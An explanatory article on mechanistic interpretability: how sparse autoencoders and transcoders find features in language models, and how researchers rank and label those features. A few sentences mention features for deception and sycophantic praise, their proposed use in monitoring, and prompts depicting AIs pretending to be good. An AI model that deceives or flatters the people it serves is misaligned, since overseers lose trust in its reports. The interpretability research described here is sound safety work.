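# Interpreting sparse features from the prompts and training text that activate them

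## What are sparse features, and why do they need to be interpreted?

A sparse feature is a learned direction in the internal activity of a neural network. Researchers find these features by training a second network, called a sparse dictionary, to express the first network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each feature has an activation value at every point in a text, which is positive where the feature fires and zero nearly everywhere else. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks through their internal computations, and is mostly used on large language models.

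Training a dictionary produces numbered directions without labels. Someone who wants to know what feature 31,164,353 represents has to look at the texts that activate it.

### The activity inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, typically a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention module moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector is a running total, known as the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update in layer $\ell$ as

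$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream that enters the layer and $h_\ell$ the one that leaves it. After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix to get a wider vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original width. The entries of the wide vector are the MLP's neurons.

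### Superposition

Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but most do not, so they are less natural units to interpret than they first seem. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire on clusters as unrelated as "poetry" and "dice". It also cites a result from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with about 307,000 neurons. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations of these neurons, only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2%, captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activity.

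The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions holds only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, so the extra features must overlap with others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced this effect by training small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all five features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, but when each was usually zero, it represented more than two, with some overlap.

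An example with two features in one dimension shows why rarity matters. Suppose a model stores both features in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$, so they point in opposite directions. The first can be read back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If $f_1 = 0.8$ and $f_2 = 0$, both values come back correctly. If $f_1 = 0.8$ and $f_2 = 0.5$, then $h = 0.3$, and the readings are 0.3 and 0, both wrong. This error is called interference. But if each feature is active on one token in a hundred, independently of the other, both are active on only one token in ten thousand. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that, for two features in one dimension, the variance that a ReLU readout fails to recover approaches zero as the features become rarer, while every linear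 readout fails to recover at least half.

Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that a network could hold its features at right angles to each other and still have polysemantic neurons if those directions were not aligned with the neuron axes. Barez and colleagues add that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even without superposition. Either way, the practical advice is to look for directions rather than neurons.

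### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the simplest dictionary that finds such directions. It takes the activity at one place in the model, expands it into a much longer list of mostly zero values, and tries to rebuild the original from that list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time the medium-sized production model of the AI company Anthropic. Their encoder computes a value for each feature $i$,

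$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i),$$

and their decoder adds the features up again:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_F.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's activity at one token, a vector of $D$ numbers scaled to a standard average size, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is its reconstruction. $F$ is the number of features. The encoder vector $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the pattern to which feature $i$ responds, and the bias $b_i$ shifts the point at which it starts to fire. The decoder vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ contributes to the reconstruction, and $\mathbf{c}$ is a constant vector that belongs to no feature. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the loss

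$$L = \operatorname{mean}\Big(|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{F} |\mathbf{v}_i|\,f_i(\mathbf{x})\Big),$$

in which the mean runs over the training tokens and $|\cdot|$ is the length of a vector. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises activity in the dictionary and so pushes most features to zero on any given token, and the number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

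Templeton and colleagues call the product $|\mathbf{v}_i|\,f_i(\mathbf{x})$ the feature activation. The product includes the decoder vector's length because the encoder value $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ has no fixed scale. A feature with value 4 and a decoder vector of length 1 adds as much to the reconstruction as one with value 0.4 and a decoder vector of length 10. If the penalty counted only $f_i$, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the encoder values and lengthening the decoder vectors, with no gain in sparsity. Many other SAEs fix every decoder vector at length 1, so the encoder value and the feature activation are the same number.

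Later dictionaries often replace the ReLU with TopK or JumpReLU. TopK keeps the $k$ largest encoder values at each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, keeps values above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero. If three features have encoder values of 3.1, 1.5 and 0.2, ReLU keeps all three, TopK with $k=1$ keeps only the first, and JumpReLU with thresholds of 1 keeps the first two. The number of active features is therefore the same at every token under TopK but varies around a target under JumpReLU. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) used a JumpReLU dictionary with a target of 50 active features per token.

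### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes a state of the model. It does not describe the step that led from one state to the next, and much of the interesting computation happens in those steps, inside the MLPs. A transcoder covers one of them: it reads the input of an MLP and predicts that MLP's output. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on a software library for tracing features through a model, put both kinds of dictionary under one formula,

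$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}' = \mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activity that the dictionary reads, $\mathbf{z}$ the list of feature values, $\sigma$ a function such as ReLU, TopK or JumpReLU, and $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}'$ the prediction of some target activity $\mathbf{h}'$. In an SAE the target is $\mathbf{h}$ itself. In a transcoder $\mathbf{h}$ is the MLP's input and $\mathbf{h}'$ its output.

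A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) goes further. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer but contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. In the notation of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}\mathbf{W}^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'},$$

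where $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ holds the feature values at layer $\ell'$ and $\mathbf{W}^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the decoder from layer $\ell'$ to layer $\ell$. With one transcoder per layer, a concept that persists through ten layers may turn up as ten separate features. A CLT can represent it once.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are large because every pair of an earlier and a later layer needs its own decoder. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. Barez and colleagues' parameter formula gives such a CLT about 20 billion parameters, roughly twenty times as many as the model it describes.

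### Addresses and scale

When every layer has its own dictionary, a (layer, feature) pair identifies each feature by its layer and its index in that layer's dictionary. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses the pattern L{layer}F{feature}, so L8F3829 would be feature 3829 in layer 8. Feature 3829 in layer 9 is a different feature with no special relation to it. The pair doesn't include the token position, because one feature can fire at many positions. When the position matters, it is added as another index, as in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), where $a^{(\ell)}_{i,t,f}$ is the activation of feature $f$ in layer $\ell$ at token $t$ of example $i$.

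Templeton and colleagues worked at a single layer, so their feature addresses give the dictionary instead of the layer. They trained three dictionaries, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features, usually called 1M, 4M and 34M. In all three, an average token activated fewer than 300 features, which in the largest is fewer than one in 100,000. Those features explained at least 65% of the variance of the model's activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Over a sample of ten million tokens, about 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary and 65% of those in the largest never activated, which left the 34M dictionary with about 12 million live features. The CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues are of similar size, with up to 30 million features across all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku and about a hundred active at each token position.

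Even 12 million live features do not cover everything a model has learned. Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Larger dictionaries also split concepts into more features. One "San Francisco" feature in the 1M dictionary corresponds to two in the 4M and eleven in the 34M. A feature therefore belongs to a particular dictionary, and it would be rash to treat it as a fixed part of the model that any dictionary would find.

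### Why the features have no names

The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features, and the training data are unlabeled vectors, so nothing in training specifies what a feature means. The numbering of features is also arbitrary, because swapping features 12 and 4,000,000, together with their encoder and decoder vectors, does not change the loss. Researchers choose the concept a supervised probe will detect before they train it, whereas they name a dictionary feature only after training, if at all.

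There is some reason to expect that sparse features can be interpreted. Templeton and colleagues had a language model explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then use the explanations to predict their activity on new text. The predictions were clearly better for features on average. The features also weren't just copies of individual neurons. For 82% of the features sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. But there are too many features to inspect by hand. At one minute per feature, the 12 million live features of the largest dictionary would take 200,000 hours, or about a hundred working years.

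### The two lookups

The basic method narrows the task with two lookups. The first runs the model and its dictionaries on a prompt, ranks the (layer, feature) pairs by activation, and keeps the top few. The second searches a large collection of text for the sequences that most strongly activate each of those features. A short description of what those sequences have in common becomes the feature's label.

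Templeton and colleagues took the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and looked up the features most active on its last word. The most active was 34M/31164353. The prompt alone doesn't show what this feature represents, because a feature for bridges, for San Francisco or for the word "Golden" might equally fire there. They then retrieved the 20 texts in their dataset that activated the feature most strongly. The passages they print range from a travel account to film dialogue, but all mention that one bridge, so they labelled the feature "Golden Gate Bridge". The second-ranked feature responds to the word "bridge" in several languages, and the fifth to the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

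A feature's label is sometimes a word that the prompt does not contain. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, an open model, the text "Someone who handles financial records is". The model continued with "an", the right article for "accountant". To find features that represented the coming noun, they took the features active at the last token, "is", and kept any that directly raised the noun's score or had the noun in at least five of their ten top-activating texts. These included an "accountant" feature, which could not have been named from the prompt alone because it was active there on the word "is".

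### What labels are for

The "accountant" feature comes from a circuit graph, a diagram whose nodes are active features and whose arrows show how much one feature raises or lowers another. Ameisen and colleagues report that such a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, even after pruning. A reader needs labels to group the nodes and follow a path from "accountant" to features that promote "a" or "an", and from there to the output.

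Labels also help researchers choose which features to steer, which means holding them at an artificial value while the model writes. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed activation, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. They could pick that feature from millions because they had automatically written labels, which they described as a kind of "variable name".

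A third use is checking a model's behaviour. The same dictionaries contain features with labels such as deception, sycophantic praise and unsafe code, and the hope is to raise an alarm when they fire. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that the existence of a feature for lying does not show that the model lies, since a model needs some representation of lying to understand a novel. They also stated that their work had not shown any of these features to be useful for safety in practice.

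## How are the most active features on a prompt ranked?

The first lookup takes a prompt and returns a short list of (layer, feature) pairs. It needs one run of the model and one pass through the encoder of each dictionary. Write $a_{\ell,t,f}$ for the activation of feature $f$ in layer $\ell$ at token $t$. The algorithm is:

1. Run the model on the prompt and, at every layer, save the activity that the dictionary reads.
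2. Encode that activity at every token to get the values $a_{\ell,t,f}$.
3. Reduce over tokens, so that each pair has a single score. With the maximum, for example, the score is $s_{\ell,f} = \max_t a_{\ell,t,f}$.
4. Sort the pairs from all layers by score.
5. Keep the first $k$.

Finding and ranking the active features takes little computation. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) used a dictionary of 16,384 features at layer 12 of Gemma 3 4B IT, a Google chat model with 34 layers. A dictionary of that size at every layer would give 557,056 pairs of layer and feature, or about 11 million activations for a prompt of 20 tokens. Lee found an average of 10.9 active features at the one token examined in each prompt. At that rate, only about 7,400 of the activations would be nonzero and need sorting. Encoding would take about 1.4 billion multiplications per token across all layers,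 compared with roughly 4 billion for the model itself.

The third and fourth steps are the difficult ones. Different reductions give different lists. An activation of 20 does not mean the same thing in every layer, but sorting over all layers treats it as if it did.

### Reducing over tokens

An invented prompt of ten tokens activates three features. Feature A fires at 30 on one token in the middle, feature B at 8 on each of the last five, and feature C at 2 on all ten.

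| Feature | Maximum | Mean | Last token | Tokens fired on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **30** | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 8 | **4** | **8** | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | **10** |

Ranking by the maximum puts A first. This works well for things that occur once in a text, such as a name, and it is the default in the feature search of Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries. But a single odd token can determine the whole ranking. Every feature also has more chances to reach a high value in a long prompt, so maxima from texts of different lengths are hard to compare.

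Ranking by mean activation puts B first because B stays active across the prompt. The mean tends to favor features for a passage's topic or language, and it lowers the rank of features that respond strongly but briefly. If A's prompt were 100 tokens long instead of 10, A's mean would fall from 3 to 0.3, but its maximum would still be 30.

Another method ranks features by how many tokens they fire on, regardless of how strongly they fire. Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, describes a second Neuronpedia search that sorts this way by default. For a text about the Magna Carta, the top feature fired on 14 tokens and was labeled "historical references", a reasonable summary of the text. But a feature that fires on almost everything would rank even higher, so this method needs a filter to exclude such features.

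Ranking features by their activation on one chosen token is the most specific option, and it helps when the researcher knows which token to examine. Lee used the last token of each prompt because the model's answer starts right after it. Neuronpedia also lets the user choose several tokens and rank features by their summed activation over them. Its documentation uses the example of a sentence about Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*. When the user selects only the tokens of the title, the top result becomes a feature that activates on "Great", which matches the selected text but is probably not what a reader interested in the novel wanted.

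The "Golden Gate Bridge" lookup in Claude 3 Sonnet also used one chosen token. Templeton and colleagues list the five features of their largest dictionary with the highest activation on "Bridge":

1. 34M/31164353, the Golden Gate Bridge itself
2. 34M/17589304, the word "bridge" in several languages
3. 34M/26596740, words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate"
4. 34M/21213725, the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, also across languages, as in "Königin-Luise-Brücke"
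5. 34M/27724527, names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

The five features overlap, but one responds to a particular structure, another to a class of places, and the other three to words in different settings. The first feature's label alone would therefore describe only part of what is active on that token. These five are easy to rank because they all come from one dictionary at one layer and their activations are on one scale.

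### Why raw values from different layers are not comparable

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the residual vector tends to get longer. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) measured the vector's average length over ten million tokens in six models from Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, and found that it increases across layers.

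Longer vectors lead to larger activations. Suppose a dictionary with decoder vectors of length 1 reconstructs an activity vector as $\mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i\mathbf{v}_i$. If a later layer held the same pattern at five times the length, the reconstruction would be

$$5\,\mathbf{c} + \sum_i (5 f_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i.$$

If a later layer had the same directions $\mathbf{v}_i$ as an earlier one but every activation was five times as large, a ranking by raw activation would consist mostly of features from the later layer, even though the content had not changed.

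Real dictionaries show a similar pattern. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) plotted the highest dataset activations of the first 50 features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, a smaller Google model. Features in later layers typically had much higher top activations. For transcoders, the relevant scale is that of the MLP outputs, which can also vary widely. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) trained transcoders on FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model, and had to correct for MLP outputs that differed by an order of magnitude between layers.

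The training recipe also affects the scale. Templeton and colleagues rescale the model's activity before encoding it, so that its average squared length equals the number of dimensions. Other researchers rescale differently or not at all. Even the same recipe can give different scales on different models. Mazur and colleagues applied theirs to two other image models, FLUX.1[dev] and SD3.5-medium. Among the features they chose to trace, the median value before the ReLU was 21.8 in FLUX.1[dev] and 2.0 in SD3.5-medium. They had adjusted the reconstruction term of the loss, but not the sparsity penalty, for the size of the MLP outputs, so the penalty had less effect on the smaller activations. The same thing can happen wherever the size of the target changes and the penalty does not, including between layers of one model.

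In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. The feature's activation alone is therefore a poor measure of how much it writes in total, and the lengths of its decoder vectors can reasonably be added up in more than one way.

Lawson and colleagues avoid part of the problem by training one SAE on the residual stream of all layers together, after standardising the activity vectors to zero mean and unit variance. A feature then has the same encoder and decoder at layer 3 and layer 9, so its two activations are easier to compare. This requires training a new dictionary. Most published dictionaries cover a single layer, so their activations have to be corrected after encoding.

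### Corrections

**Decoder length.** The mildest correction multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's decoder vector:

$$s_{\ell,t,f} = a_{\ell,t,f}\,|\mathbf{v}_{\ell,f}|.$$

Templeton and colleagues call the result the feature activation. It puts the features of one dictionary on a common scale but doesn't correct for the growth of the residual stream, so a contribution of length 20 is a smaller share of a longer residual stream vector.

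For a CLT, Ameisen and colleagues join all the decoder vectors of a feature end to end and use the length of the result in their sparsity penalty. If $\mathbf{v}^{\ell\to\ell'}_f$ is the decoder vector from layer $\ell$ to layer $\ell'$, that length is

$$|\mathbf{V}_{\ell,f}| = \sqrt{\sum_{\ell'\ge\ell}|\mathbf{v}^{\ell\to\ell'}_f|^2}.$$

An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal of Anthropic's interpretability team, uses a plain sum of the decoder vectors' lengths for a related dictionary that reads and reconstructs several layers at once. The two formulas can rank features differently. A feature with activation 2 and decoder vectors of lengths 3 and 4 scores $2\times 5 = 10$ by the first formula and $2\times 7 = 14$ by the second. A feature with activation 2.2 and a single decoder vector of length 5 scores 11 by both, so it outranks the other feature only under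 the first formula. Both formulas tend to give higher scores to features in early layers, which have more layers to write to, and this effect is stronger with the plain sum.

**Corpus maximum.** A stronger correction compares a feature with itself. Let $M_{\ell,f}$ be the highest activation of the feature in the search corpus, a number that the second lookup produces anyway. The score is then

$$r_{\ell,f} = \frac{\max_t a_{\ell,t,f}}{M_{\ell,f}}.$$

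Here is an invented case with three pairs from different layers.

| Pair | Activation on the prompt | Corpus maximum | Ratio | Raw rank | Normalised rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 120) | 12 | 15 | 0.80 | 3 | 1 |
| (12, 87) | 20 | 80 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| (20, 33) | 45 | 300 | 0.15 | 1 | 3 |

Normalising reverses the order. Feature 33 in layer 20 has an activation of 45 but can reach 300, so this prompt activates it only weakly. Feature 120 in layer 5 is close to its highest recorded activation.

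Cardoso and colleagues use the same ratio for a different purpose. They generate prompts designed to activate a chosen feature, then divide the feature's activation on each one by its top dataset activation. Some of their prompts have a ratio above 1, so they activate the feature more than any text in the dataset does. $M$ is therefore only the highest activation found in the dataset, and a larger corpus could raise it but not lower it.

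The ratio can also give a high rank to features that hardly matter. A feature with an activation of 0.4 and a corpus maximum of 0.5 gets 0.80, the same as feature (5, 120), whose activation is thirty times larger. It is sensible to exclude features below a minimum raw activation before dividing.

**z-scores.** A z-score says how many standard deviations a value lies above its mean. There are two versions, and they do different jobs. The first uses the feature's own mean $\mu_{\ell,f}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\ell,f}$ over a corpus:

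$$z_{\ell,t,f} = \frac{a_{\ell,t,f}-\mu_{\ell,f}}{\sigma_{\ell,f}}.$$

For a sparse feature, this depends heavily on rarity. Suppose a feature fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, always at the same value $m$. Its mean is $pm$ and its standard deviation is $m\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so whenever it fires its z-score is

$$\frac{m-pm}{m\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

Because $m$ cancels, a feature's scale no longer affects its score. But a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 scores about 100, while one that fires on one token in 10 scores 3, whatever the prompt is about. Real features vary in how strongly they fire, so they don't follow the formula exactly, but very rare features will still tend to rank highest.

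The second version takes the mean and standard deviation over all the features of one dictionary. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses it to put two contrasts between sets of prompts on one scale before averaging them. This version subtracts the same mean from every feature in the dictionary and divides by the same standard deviation, so it changes how features compare between layers but not their order within a layer. It suits someone who trusts the ranking within each dictionary and only wants to merge the lists.

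**Rarity weights.** The last correction lowers the scores of frequent features, and it comes from search engines. In 1972 Spärck Jones proposed inverse document frequency (IDF), which gives more weight to words that occur in few documents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula, which becomes, with features in place of words,

$$\mathrm{IDF}_{\ell,f} = \log\frac{N}{n_{\ell,f}},$$

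where $N$ is the number of texts in the collection and $n_{\ell,f}$ the number in which the feature fires. The score is the activation times this weight. A feature that fires in every text has weight zero.

In the same invented example, (5, 120) fires in one text in 10,000, (12, 87) in every second text and (20, 33) in one text in 1,000. With natural logarithms, their weights are 9.2, 0.69 and 6.9. Multiplying the weights by the raw activations gives 111, 14 and 311, so (20, 33) still leads, because rarity weights don't correct for differences in scale between features. Multiplying them by the ratios in the table gives 7.4, 0.17 and 1.0, so (5, 120) stays first and the common feature (12, 87) drops to last.

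*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) ranks the features of an SAE trained on the vectors that a search system computes for whole passages. Without the weights, common and abstract features such as feature 8033, "Definitions and concept distinctions in text", dominated the ranking for a real passage about the cost of living and inflation in the 1960s. With the weights, feature 8983, "Historical financial and social benchmarks circa 1960", came first. The weighted list clearly describes the passage better.

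The same thing happens with images. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026), which uses SAE features to search image collections, reports that about 0.8% of the active features appear in most images. Without a rarity weight, these features would dominate the scores.

The best evidence that rarity weights matter comes from a task of matching theorems that may be written in different proof-checking languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares SAE features with the model's ordinary activity vectors on this task. Without rarity weights, the features did worse in 15 of 18 comparisons and led by at most 0.012 in the other three. With the weights, they beat the baselines across the layers and dictionary sizes tested. Weighting alone wasn't enough, since a random dictionary with the same size, sparsity and weights stayed below the ordinary vectors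 on every task. These retrieval tests show that rarity weights pick out features that distinguish one text from another, which is close to what a label needs but not identical.

### A published rule that combines strength and frequency

Researchers with a new dictionary often want a list of features worth looking at before they have any particular prompt in mind. Mazur and colleagues built a score for this from two of the quantities above. They ran 100,000 prompts through FLUX.1[schnell], which turns noise into a picture in four steps, and recorded each feature's maximum over tokens or image patches for every prompt and step. The score of feature $f$ is its best result over the steps $\tau$:

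$$\mathrm{score}_f = \max_\tau\, Z_{f,\tau}\sqrt{q_{f,\tau}}, \quad\text{where}\quad Z_{f,\tau} = \frac{M_{f,\tau}-\mu_{f,\tau}}{\sigma_{f,\tau}+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $M_{f,\tau}$ is the highest of the maxima recorded at that step, $\mu_{f,\tau}$ and $\sigma_{f,\tau}$ are their mean and standard deviation, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The frequency $q_{f,\tau}$ is the share of prompts on which $f$ is among the 128 most active features. The paper uses the score to pick 256 of the 49,152 features in each transcoder for its visualisations.

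A feature with $Z=40$ that makes the top 128 on one prompt in 10,000 scores $40\times 0.01=0.4$, while one with $Z=12$ that makes it on 4% of prompts scores $12\times 0.2=2.4$. The factor $\sqrt{q}$ lowers the scores of features that react to only a few unusual prompts, and the derivation above explains why it is needed. If a feature fires at one fixed value on a fraction $p$ of prompts, and is in the top 128 each time, then $Z=\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and $q=p$. Its score is $\sqrt{1-p}$, which is close to 1 for every rare feature. Rarity therefore no longer raises the score, and features are instead separated by how far their peaks rise above their usual level.

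The rule still selects features that respond to the format of the text. At layer 18, most of the text features it selected fired on control tokens, especially the marker that ends every prompt. Another fired mainly on the first token, typically the word "A". Mazur and colleagues suggest that by this depth the model has passed the content of the prompt to the part that handles the image. If so, the score correctly reflects a layer with little lexical content left. Either way, these features are of little use for finding out what a particular prompt is about.

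### What crowds the top of the list

Templeton and colleagues found that the features with the highest activations on a prompt often had to do with syntax, punctuation, specific words or other details unrelated to the concept they were looking for. A chat model's template adds tokens that mark the start and end of each turn. These tokens are the same in every conversation, so a feature that responds strongly to them can appear on every list. Skipping their positions when reducing activations across tokens to one score per feature removes features that fire only there. Comparing the prompt with others that lack the concept removes many of the other irrelevant features.

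The start-of-sequence token distorts the ranking most. Many models put it in front of every text, so it carries no information about the prompt. Lin warns that activations on it can be high enough to crowd out the other results, so Neuronpedia has a switch to hide it. Researchers also leave it out when they collect activations in bulk. For example, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) masks the token, where there is one, in its cache of ten million tokens.

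Hiding the first token is not always enough, because a few dimensions of the residual stream take enormous values, called massive activations, at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined their effect on SAEs in ten models. In the middle layers, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). An SAE has to reconstruct PC1, and a TopK dictionary can do this with many different sets of features.

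Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much worse the model predicted text when each one was set to zero, rather than by activation. They then retrained the same SAE from other random starting points to check whether the top-ranked features came back, counting two features as a match if their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match in a separate run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

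The cause was a group of 38 to 106 features in each model, about 1% of those that ever fire, that together reconstruct PC1. Each feature points only partly along PC1, and the others have to cancel the rest of its direction. Removing one feature breaks this cancellation, which causes most of the damage.

There is good reason to expect the same features near the top of a ranking by activation, although these counts do not translate directly into one. All the decoder vectors in this study have length 1, so a feature whose cosine with PC1 is 0.2 must reach an activation of 5 to contribute 1 unit along PC1, and the component along PC1 is very large. In Llama-3.1-8B, these features fire almost only on the start-of-sequence token, which would explain why that token dominates a ranking by maximum activation.

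Leaving out the first position cut PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in that model. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%, so the usual fix would do little there. Delisle and Tan offer two other remedies. The first drops the features aligned with PC1 from the ranking, which needs no retraining. The second removes PC1 from the activity before training the SAE and adds it back to the output afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

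Some dictionaries do not have this problem. It did not appear with TopK dictionaries in the two Gemma 2 models. SAEs with a plain ReLU and a penalty on activation size, the kind Templeton and colleagues trained, shared at least 95% of their top 50 features in all eight models compared. It helps to know how a dictionary was trained before trusting the top of its list.

Vector length can also distort a ranking even when no special token is involved. Lee gave Gemma 3 4B IT 85 short statements, some coherent and others contradictory or paradoxical, and looked for features that were more active on one kind than on the others. Several candidates fired on nearly every prompt and differed only in strength. The activations of some of these dense candidates correlated strongly with the length of the residual vector, by up to 0.91 in absolute value, so a higher activation on contradictions might only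 reflect a longer vector. A quick check is to divide each activation by the length of its token's vector. This cannot change the order of features at a single token, because they all share one divisor, but it can change comparisons between tokens, prompts or layers.

The remaining features are dense for other reasons. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, define a dense feature as one that fires on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether these features are errors introduced by training, they took an SAE from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace spanned by its dense features, and trained a new SAE on the model's activity with that subspace removed. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared as before. So the density comes from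 the model's activity and not from the SAE's training procedure.

Many of these features also have a recognisable function. Some track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, and others follow parts of speech. Others raise the scores of tokens with a particular first letter. For example, feature 15287 in layer 25 fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Another pair affects how spread out the model's next-token predictions are. The model has to do all of this on almost any text, so we learn little about the prompt from finding such a feature at the top of a list.

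Another group of dense features is harder to dismiss. Sun and colleagues found pairs that point in nearly opposite directions and whose meaning seems to depend on the text. In one passage, features 7541 and 2009 of layer 12 separated facts about a casino from a search for a buyer. In another, they separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one feature or the other and asked a language model which feature's example texts the output resembled. The answer was "unclear" 4% of the time when the examples came from the same passage, and 71% of the time when they came from other passages. If these features do take on a new meaning in each text, a high rank is informative about the prompt, but the second lookup will still fail to name them. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that the features have a fixed meaning that is hard to describe.

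A density filter is useful but should not be applied automatically. Neuronpedia provides one as a slider that hides features above a chosen frequency. In a demonstration, Lin searched for a feature that responds to words starting with "z". Lin had to raise the threshold because such a general feature fires in more texts than one for "zebra", and a stricter filter might have hidden it. The search found the feature, which activated on all 427 words in a list of Scrabble words beginning with "z".

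## How are several prompts combined to isolate a concept?

The features that rank highest on a single prompt often reflect its wording or punctuation more than its subject. A differently worded prompt on the same subject should activate the subject's features again but not most of the others. Researchers therefore look for features that activate across a set of prompts about a concept, and they usually compare that set with a second set that doesn't involve the concept.

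### Positive and negative prompts

Templeton and colleagues used two filters on Claude 3 Sonnet. They kept the features that were active on every prompt about a concept, and they often added "negative" prompts and removed any feature active on those. If $s_f(x)$ is the score of feature $f$ on prompt $x$, a feature passes both filters when

$$\min_{x\in P} s_f(x) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{x\in N} s_f(x) = 0,$$

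where $P$ is the set of prompts about the concept and $N$ the set of negative prompts. Most sets contained only a handful of prompts. In some cases a Claude 3 model wrote them, for instance when the researchers wanted varied examples of "AIs pretending to be good".

Requiring a feature to fire on every prompt in a set mainly removes features that fire rarely, while negative prompts mainly remove features that fire often. Suppose a dictionary has a million features that are irrelevant to the concept, and each fires on 2% of prompts at random. About 20,000 of them fire on any one prompt, but only about 8 fire on all three prompts of a set. A feature for commas that fires on 95% of prompts has an 86% chance of firing on all three, but only a 1 in 400 chance of staying silent on two negative prompts.

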